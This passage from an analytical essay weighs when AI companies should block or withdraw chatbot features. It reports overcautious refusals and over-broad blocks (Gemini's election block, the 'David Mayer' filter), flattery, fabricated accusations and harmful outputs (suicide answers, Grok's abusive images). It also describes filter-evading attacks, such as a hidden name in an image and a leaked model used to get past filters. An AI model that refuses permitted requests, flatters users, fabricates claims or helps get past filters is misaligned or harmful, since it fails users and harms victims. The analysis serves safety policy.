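A model can also make both kinds of mistake at once. 404 Media reported on a study published in August 2025 in which ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions about suicide 78 per cent of the time, while the chatbots tested hesitated to answer people looking for therapeutic help. Making ChatGPT stricter overall would have made that hesitation worse.

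Counting refusals misses milder forms of withdrawal. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, which is the opposite of good clinical practice. They tested only this model but suggest that others may behave similarly. A user could easily feel abandoned by a reply that would not be counted as a refusal.

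OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) notes that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies, although people also ask chatbots about everyday stress or difficult relationships. The benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covers both kinds of conversation and grades answers on helpfulness as well as safety. A company that tests only emergencies won't notice if a new safeguard makes its answers to everyday questions unhelpful.

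### Silent runs and appeals

Benchmarks don't show how many real users a classifier will block, so a company can test it on live traffic before enforcing it. The classifier records what it would have blocked, but users still get their answers. Reviewers then read a random sample of the flagged requests and count the harmless ones. They should also read some of the unflagged requests to look for harmful ones the classifier missed.

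The new protection is off during a silent run, which is acceptable if an older safeguard is still running or if a bad answer would do little harm. A silent run would have been a poor choice for Grok in January 2026, when users were already making thousands of abusive images. In an emergency, a company can enforce the block first and then review a sample of what it stopped.

Some real classifiers block very little. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that their system raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 successor had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent. But these figures, like Anthropic's session figure for Fable 5, are averages over all traffic.

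Appeals from blocked users are useful for finding groups of similar mistakes, such as a classifier that stops nurses who ask about dosage, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many blocks are wrong. If 500 people appeal and reviewers side with 400, that doesn't mean 80 per cent of all blocks were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Most users will close the window instead of appealing, and nobody can appeal against a restriction they can't see, like the one Anthropic first planned for AI research in Fable 5.

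### When the harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million questions, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95 per cent of the harmful questions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful questions | 950 | 50 |
| 9,999,000 harmless questions | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

The classifier blocks 950 harmful questions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the questions it blocks are harmless. It catches 95 per cent of harmful questions and wrongly blocks only 1 per cent of harmless ones, but harmless questions are far more common.

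A ratio of 1,000 in 10 million is realistic for some serious problems. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages, the same proportion, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. It warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

Catching more of the harmful questions helps little. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch 99 per cent of them would stop another 40. If that also doubled the false positives, the classifier would block another 100,000 harmless questions, or 2,500 for each extra harmful one. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would help far more, but the classifier would still block about ten harmless questions for every harmful one.

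A second check can help. If a slower, more thorough classifier with the same error rates reviewed only what the first one flagged, the two together would stop about 900 harmful questions and 1,000 harmless ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two classifiers often misclassify the same requests.

Small benchmarks can't detect very low false positive rates. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that answered all 250 of XSTest's harmless questions could still refuse up to 1.2 per cent of similar ones. At that rate, 10 million harmless questions would lead to 120,000 mistaken blocks. XSTest's questions are deliberately tricky, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but a company needs a large silent run to measure it.

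The harm from mistakes also depends on what "blocked" means. If the classifier only adds a helpline number to the answer, 100,000 mistakes do very little harm, but if it ends the conversation, many people lose something they needed.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT gave an error message and ended the chat when they asked it to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica attributed this to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output for those names, whatever the conversation was about.

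The filter probably began as a targeted fix. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first saw his name break the chatbot in mid-2023.

Turley, a law professor, had a similar experience after ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him and a Washington Post article about it. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, writes that his name then produced errors for more than a year and that OpenAI never contacted him. The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the story, but also from discussing his books.

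Even a rule that matches only a few names covers everyone who shares one of them and every harmless reason to mention them. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake, and soon removed the block. It wouldn't discuss which David Mayer, if any, the tool had been meant to protect. The best-known candidate in the press was a theatre professor in Manchester who had died in 2023. He had spent his last years dealing with frozen payments and cancelled travel because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name, according to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*.

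The filter also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint text inside a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have known why. A website owner could have tried the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

The block also gave only partial protection, because OpenAI's API still handled the names and other companies' products could have repeated the false stories. The Washington Post had found Microsoft's Bing repeating the claim about Turley.

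A better filter would have blocked only the false claim, such as Turley's name together with an accusation of harassment. That is harder to build, because a model can word the same accusation in many ways, but testers could have checked it with rewordings its developers hadn't seen. A short trial of the original filter, logging matches without blocking them, would probably have shown that it would also block class lists and responses about other people named David Mayer.

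The people on the list had no obvious way to object. OpenAI told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy. But Zittrain hadn't asked OpenAI to block his name, and Turley wanted the false story corrected.

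## Choosing how much to withdraw

After a failure, a company has to judge what caused it, whether software can separate risky requests from harmless ones, how bad the worst plausible outcome is, and what users will get in place of whatever it withdraws. The table compares thirteen company responses on those points and on what happened afterwards.

| Case | Cause known? | Boundary detectable? | Worst plausible harm | Fallback | What the company withdrew or changed | Time to reopening | Recurrence |
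|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Partly | Length yes, tone no | Distress to a vulnerable user | A new chat or ordinary search | Long chats and talk about itself | Six weeks for most of the limit | Outbursts mostly stopped |
| Tessa, 2023 | By the vendor | Yes, one feature | Death from an eating disorder | Screening tool, text line | The whole chatbot | No date given | Twice before the withdrawal |
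| Replika, 2023 | Yes, no age checks | Poorly, by age | Sexual content reaching children | The same companion, without the feature | Erotic roleplay, worldwide | Seven weeks, for older accounts | Age checks still deficient in 2025 |
| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | Yes, within days | Partly | Offence, false history | Other image generators | All pictures of people | Six months to a year | No published rate |
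| Gemini on elections, 2024 | Only in general terms | Poorly, by wording | Lost votes, false scandals | Google Search | Nearly all election questions | More than a year | Needless refusal in AI Mode, 2026 |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Mostly | Partly | Injury from absurd advice | Ordinary results | Strange searches, some sources | Stayed on | Glue advice returned in June |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Mostly | No, any subject | Delusion, suicide | The previous version | One model version | About a day to switch | Milder form remained |
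| Apple's summaries, 2025 | Partly | Yes, by app | Readers believing false news | The original headlines | All news and entertainment apps | Six months, in a beta | Odd examples, no rate |
| Character.AI, 2025 | Partly | Roughly, by estimated age | Suicide | Story and video tools | Open-ended chat for minors | No reopening announced | Unknown |
| Liver tests, 2026 | Mostly | Yes, by type of question | Missed liver disease | Ordinary results | Two search phrases | Not announced | Under other wordings, at first |
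| Grok's pictures, 2026 | Yes | Mostly | Sexual images of children | Other photo editors | One kind of request, route by route | Never fully closed | Repeated |
| Fable 5 suspension, 2026 | Yes | Technique yes, nationality no | Cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 | The whole model | 19 days | Over 99 per cent of the known technique blocked |
| Fable 5 and biology, 2026 | Precaution, no public failure | Poorly at first | Mass death | A weaker Claude model | Almost all biology | Two months, for everyday questions | No published miss rate |

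The severity of a failure explains little about how much the company withdrew. Google's response to Gemini's pictures was far broader than xAI's response to Grok's pictures, although Grok's did far more harm.

Restrictions seem to work better when their boundaries are easy to detect. Apple could sort alerts by app and Microsoft could count turns, so both could enforce their limits exactly, while Google's filter was often wrong about which questions were about elections.

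The recurrence column makes shutoffs look better than they are, since a feature that is off can't fail. Targeted fixes are probably underrated because of how the cases were chosen, as a fix that works within an hour rarely becomes news. Most of what we know about the causes comes from the companies, which often changed several things at once. Almost any theory could fit thirteen famous cases with seven characteristics each, so the cases can illustrate a rule for choosing how much to withdraw but can't prove it.

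### A threshold for answering

Let *B* be the net benefit of a good answer over the fallback, and *H* the net harm of a bad answer, also compared with the fallback. If the chance of a bad answer is *p*, answering brings an average gain of (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Declining brings zero, because the user gets the fallback. The company should therefore answer only when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If a bad answer does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is 1 per cent.

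The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the underlying rule in 1970 for systems that can decline to classify something. In Chow's version, a correct decision has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and declining has a penalty of *c*. The system should decline when its chance of being wrong is greater than *c*. For a chatbot, declining is worse than a good answer by *B*, and a bad answer is worse than a good one by *B* + *H*, so *c* is *B*/(*B* + *H*).

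Deciding whether to answer requires only finding whether the chance of error is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where confidence levels of 88 and 96 per cent lead to the same decision because 80 per cent is enough.

A company deciding on a shutoff applies this rule to the average for a whole topic, while one deciding on a targeted fix applies it to each request. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of a chatbot's medical answers are bad and the threshold is 1 per cent. If the company can only leave medicine on or turn it off, it should turn it off. But suppose the chatbot gives bad answers to only 0.1 per cent of simple questions, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and to 19 per cent of the rest. If the company can tell the two kinds apart, it should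 keep answering the simple questions and block the others.

### Ten million questions

In the previous section's example, 1,000 of the 10 million questions were harmful. The classifier caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Response | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions blocked | Better than the row above when *H*/*B* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
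| Answer everything | 1,000 | 0 | |
| Use the classifier | 50 | 99,990 | About 105 |
| Shut off the topic | 0 | 9,999,000 | About 198,000 |

Compared with answering everything, the classifier prevents 950 harmful answers and blocks 99,990 harmless questions. It is worth using if 950*H* is greater than 99,990*B*, so *H*/*B* must be above about 105. A full shutoff prevents only 50 more harmful answers than the classifier and blocks 9,899,010 more harmless questions, so it is better than the classifier only if *H*/*B* is above about 198,000.

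The two thresholds are so far apart because blocking the riskiest 1 per cent of the traffic removes 95 per cent of the harm. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's work to measurements in physics, describes the same pattern, in which declining more cases reduces errors quickly at first, then more and more slowly.

Without the classifier, the company would have to choose between answering everything and shutting off the topic, and the shutoff would be better once *H*/*B* exceeded 9,999. For any ratio between roughly 10,000 and 198,000, the company should therefore shut off the topic until it has the classifier, then reopen it, even if the harm and the users haven't changed.

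The second classifier described earlier changes the choice again, because the two together stop about 900 harmful questions and only 1,000 harmless ones. Using both is worthwhile even if a bad answer does only slightly more harm than a good one does good. Blocking everything the first classifier flags is better only when *H*/*B* exceeds about 2,100.

### What a real error rate implies

A company can also use the rule to work out how much harm it would have to expect to justify a particular block. In AlgorithmWatch's election tests, Gemini's answers through the API were wrong 45 to 60 per cent of the time. If its chatbot would have been wrong as often, blocking election questions made sense as long as a wrong answer did about as much harm as a right one did good.

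Copilot was wrong in only 5 to 10 per cent of its answers. If the blocked questions carried the same risk, a wrong answer had to do 9 to 19 times as much harm as a right one did good to justify blocking them. That could easily be true of a false voting deadline, but not of a mistake about when a party was founded.

About half of the Grok images in Bouchaud's sample showed people in minimal attire. Not all of those were abusive, but even if only one in ten of all the sampled images was, stopping the feature would have been right as long as an abusive image did more than nine times as much harm as an ordinary edit did good. A sexualised picture of a real person, posted publicly without consent, surely does that much harm.

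Health Overviews are harder to judge. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, physicians named claims to avoid for some of the Overviews, and 22.2 per cent of those Overviews made at least one such claim. That rate suggests blocking Overviews for those questions if the net harm from a bad one is more than 3.5 times the benefit of a good one. But if the ordinary search results contain the same claims nearly as often, removing the Overview prevents very little harm.

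### Poor fallbacks

Suppose a bad answer does 1,000 units of harm. If blocked users get good search results, a right answer may be worth only one unit more than those results. The ratio of harm to benefit is then 1,000, and the classifier from the example is well worth using. If blocked users get nothing, a right answer may be worth 20 units, so the ratio falls to 50 and the same classifier does more harm than good.

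Declining can also do more harm for some requests than for others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. A company could set a strict threshold for questions that a public health website answers well, and a looser one for questions that people can't get answered elsewhere.

Withdrawing some products can do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries, shutting down a model could cause deaths by breaking the software built on it. When Luka changed Replika users' companions, the users also lost more than useful answers. A company has to add such losses to *B*, and can reduce them by giving people notice or an older version.

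The harm also depends on what people can get elsewhere. Anthropic found that weaker models could already reproduce the results in the June report on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. If so, blocking those results in Fable 5 alone prevented hardly any harm. In biology, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that weren't available anywhere else. If both assessments are right, the biology block was much better justified than the June suspension, even though the suspension followed an actual incident.

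### Unknown causes and permanent harm

If engineers don't know the cause of a failure, they don't know how often it will happen. Suppose a bad answer does 5,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, so that answering does more harm than good above a threshold of about 0.02 per cent bad answers. The engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the fault affects one answer in 100,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it affects one in 100. The average of the two rates, weighted by probability, is about 0.1 per cent, which is five times the threshold even though the more likely rate is far below it.

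The company should therefore shut the product off and investigate, because leaving it on in the one case in ten where the problem is serious would be a much worse mistake than an unnecessary shutoff. In the other nine cases, the shutoff will look like an overreaction afterwards, and the company should reopen quickly.

Chow's rule works poorly when the probability estimates are badly wrong. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites Fumera and colleagues, who found this and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. A company usually has only rough estimates during an incident, so it should check whether its choice would change if the failure rate were ten times higher.

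The case for a pause is stronger when the harm it could prevent is permanent, because a delayed answer often keeps most of its value. A biology student can ask in August what Fable 5 wouldn't answer in June, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen once someone has them.

Such harm can also push *H*/*B* past 198,000. Suppose a good answer saves a student ten minutes, while a bad one has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people. A bad answer then causes one death on average. If each death takes away forty years of life, the loss is about two million times the ten minutes saved, so *H*/*B* is about two million. With the failure rates in the example, the company should block the whole topic even though its classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful questions.

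This is the best argument for Anthropic's broad block on biology, but it holds only if the risk is spread through the topic in a way the company can't detect. That is true of much professional research, but not of school biology.

### Can anyone know *H*?

It is hard to put a number on the harm of a missed diagnosis or a humiliating picture, but the company rarely needs an exact one. In the example, the classifier is the best of the three responses for every ratio between 105 and 198,000, so a company that estimated 5,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and still choose correctly.

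A company could also set limits on how often the system may decline, instead of estimating harm. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method of this kind, because how much each type of error matters is usually unknown in practice. The company might decide to block at most 1 per cent of harmless requests, then catch as many harmful ones as it can within that limit. This is easier to administer, but it still involves a judgement about how much each error matters. A company that knowingly blocks 99,990 harmless questions to stop 950 harmful ones is treating each bad answer as at least 105 times as important as a good one. It would be better to state that figure so that other people can argue with it.

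A more serious problem is that one person may benefit while another gets hurt. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical information can accept some risk for themselves, but the women whose pictures strangers gave to Grok never agreed to any. Adding up everyone's gains and losses hides that difference. When the harm falls on other people, the company should judge it from the victims' point of view and give very little weight to users' enjoyment of the feature.

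Averages can also understate the harm to a vulnerable group, such as the people with eating disorders who got Tessa's calorie advice. The company has to estimate the harm to its actual users, and to the worst-affected group among them if it can identify one.

### Publicity instead of harm

Companies may also use the wrong values of *H* and *B*. A bad answer costs a company money if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a week of bad press. A good answer is worth to the company whatever the user pays or the feature adds to sales. A company could still use those values to decide when to answer, but the decision would often be wrong for users.

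Funny or shocking failures would get too much weight because people share screenshots of them, while harm that nobody traces back to the chatbot would get too little. The cases fit this fairly well, since Google reacted much more strongly to Gemini's pictures than to the misleading answers about liver tests.

They don't show that publicity was the reason, however. xAI had plenty of bad publicity and still acted slowly, so a company's attitude to the feature must matter too. The objection is right about companies' incentives, but we can keep the rule and address the incentives through outside scrutiny. If a company published how many harmful requests its filter missed and how many harmless ones it blocked, outsiders could work out how much weight it gave to each kind of error.

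### Stopping broadly, then narrowing

The example of 10 million questions suggests a general policy for serious failures. The company stops everything that might share the fault, builds a way to separate risky requests from safe ones, and reopens each part once it passes its tests.

A fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues shows why a company's first response may have to be very broad. Attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past the filters on another company's model, which then gives out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The company can't patch the gaps fast enough, so it withdraws the model completely. It decides against keeping access for approved customers because the attackers could break into their accounts. Customers with critical services move to weaker systems or human staff. The company then uses the leaked model to train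 better detection, tests it, and restores the service.

A company can also use the decision rule to estimate how much testing it needs before it reopens. By the 3/*n* rule, it needs about 3 × (1 + *H*/*B*) representative tests without a failure to show that *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). That is 300 tests when a bad answer is 99 times as important as a good one, and about 30,000 when the ratio is 10,000.

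A ratio of two million would require six million questions. Software could generate that many, but they wouldn't be a random sample of what a determined attacker might try. Testing alone therefore can't justify reopening the most dangerous parts of biology to everyone. Checking who is asking, as Anthropic now does for some researchers, is more promising.

The closest real example of this policy is Fable 5's biology block, which Anthropic lifted first for everyday health and school questions. But the company didn't publish the test those subjects had to pass or a date for lifting the rest of the block.

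Without a review date or a test for lifting it, a temporary block can last longer than intended, as Google's election restriction did. Every broad block should have both, along with a named person responsible. If the date arrives and the test hasn't been passed, the next step should depend on how serious the harm could be. Apple could have brought its summaries back with a warning. Anthropic shouldn't open virology to everyone just because a date has passed, but it could be required to publish its reasons and say which parts it had considered reopening.

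Starting with a broad withdrawal is sometimes a mistake. If a company knows that a single satirical page caused a bad answer, it can remove that page and look for similar ones without stopping anything else. If people depend heavily on the product, as Replika's users did, even a short interruption can hurt them, so the company should withdraw only the dangerous content. Starting broadly works best when the cause is unclear, the harm is serious and the fallback is decent. Grok's image editing in January 2026 met the last two conditions so clearly that it hardly mattered how well xAI understood the cause.

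### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires companies to act on certain failures but largely lets them choose how. Its Article 20 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for purposes such as hiring. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and tell the authorities what it has done.

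Under the Act, withdrawing a system stops new supply, while recalling it also affects customers who already have it. The distinction makes sense for a machine with AI inside but means little for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers. Article 20 also doesn't explain how to choose among the four responses or mention what users lose when a company disables a useful system.

These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay includes Article 20, which is in section 3 of the Act's third chapter, because the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas'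 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

National authorities have a separate power to act against an AI system that they find presents a risk and breaks the Act. They can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, and can restrict or ban it in their own country if the company doesn't do enough. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, but while the high-risk rules are on hold, authorities can presumably use it only for breaches of other parts of the Act, such as the ban on AI "nudification".

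Most of the products in the table are general chatbots, search features and companions, so they probably aren't high-risk systems. Article 93 is more relevant to the large models behind many of them. The Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Its AI Office can first hold a formal dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding. A company could therefore keep its model on the market while it repairs the fault under supervision.

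### American rules for medical devices

American law has much older and more detailed rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* defines a correction as a repair, adjustment or relabelling that leaves the device where it is, and a removal as physically taking it somewhere else. Either can be a recall, so a software patch may be one. Switching off an online chatbot moves nothing, so it would presumably count as a correction, even though users would experience it as a withdrawal.

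The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, Class II means temporary harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III means that harm is unlikely. To choose a class, the agency considers how likely and how serious the harm is, and which groups are most at risk, such as children. These factors roughly correspond to *p* and *H*. A recall plan must also account for the "continued availability of essential products", which is part of *B*.

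A manufacturer that corrects or removes a medical device to reduce a health risk must report this to the FDA within 10 working days, even if a user's mistake caused the problem. During a recall, the FDA usually wants progress reports every two to four weeks, and it ends the recall once the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the device. AI companies could usefully copy this practice, because a block is harder to forget if somebody has to report on it every month. The FDA's "effectiveness checks" establish whether customers received the notice and acted on it, so AI companies would need to change them to test whether a repaired chatbot still gives bad advice when a question is reworded.

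Recalls are almost always voluntary, but the FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device if it has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The FDA distinguishes recalls from ordinary enhancements mainly by whether the device violates the law.

None of this applies to software that isn't legally a medical device. Federal law excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA revised its guidance on that exclusion in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found useful clarifications but no fundamental change. According to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency wouldn't respond to one inaccurate result from a general information tool such as ChatGPT or Google by deciding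 that "we got to shut this down". He said it would still guard against major safety concerns.

Makary was right that one wrong result is a poor reason to close a service that millions of people use. The FDA would need to know how often such results occur and how much harm they do. But a company whose chatbot isn't a medical device has no duty under these rules to report either.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper contains 26 questions and isn't even draft guidance.
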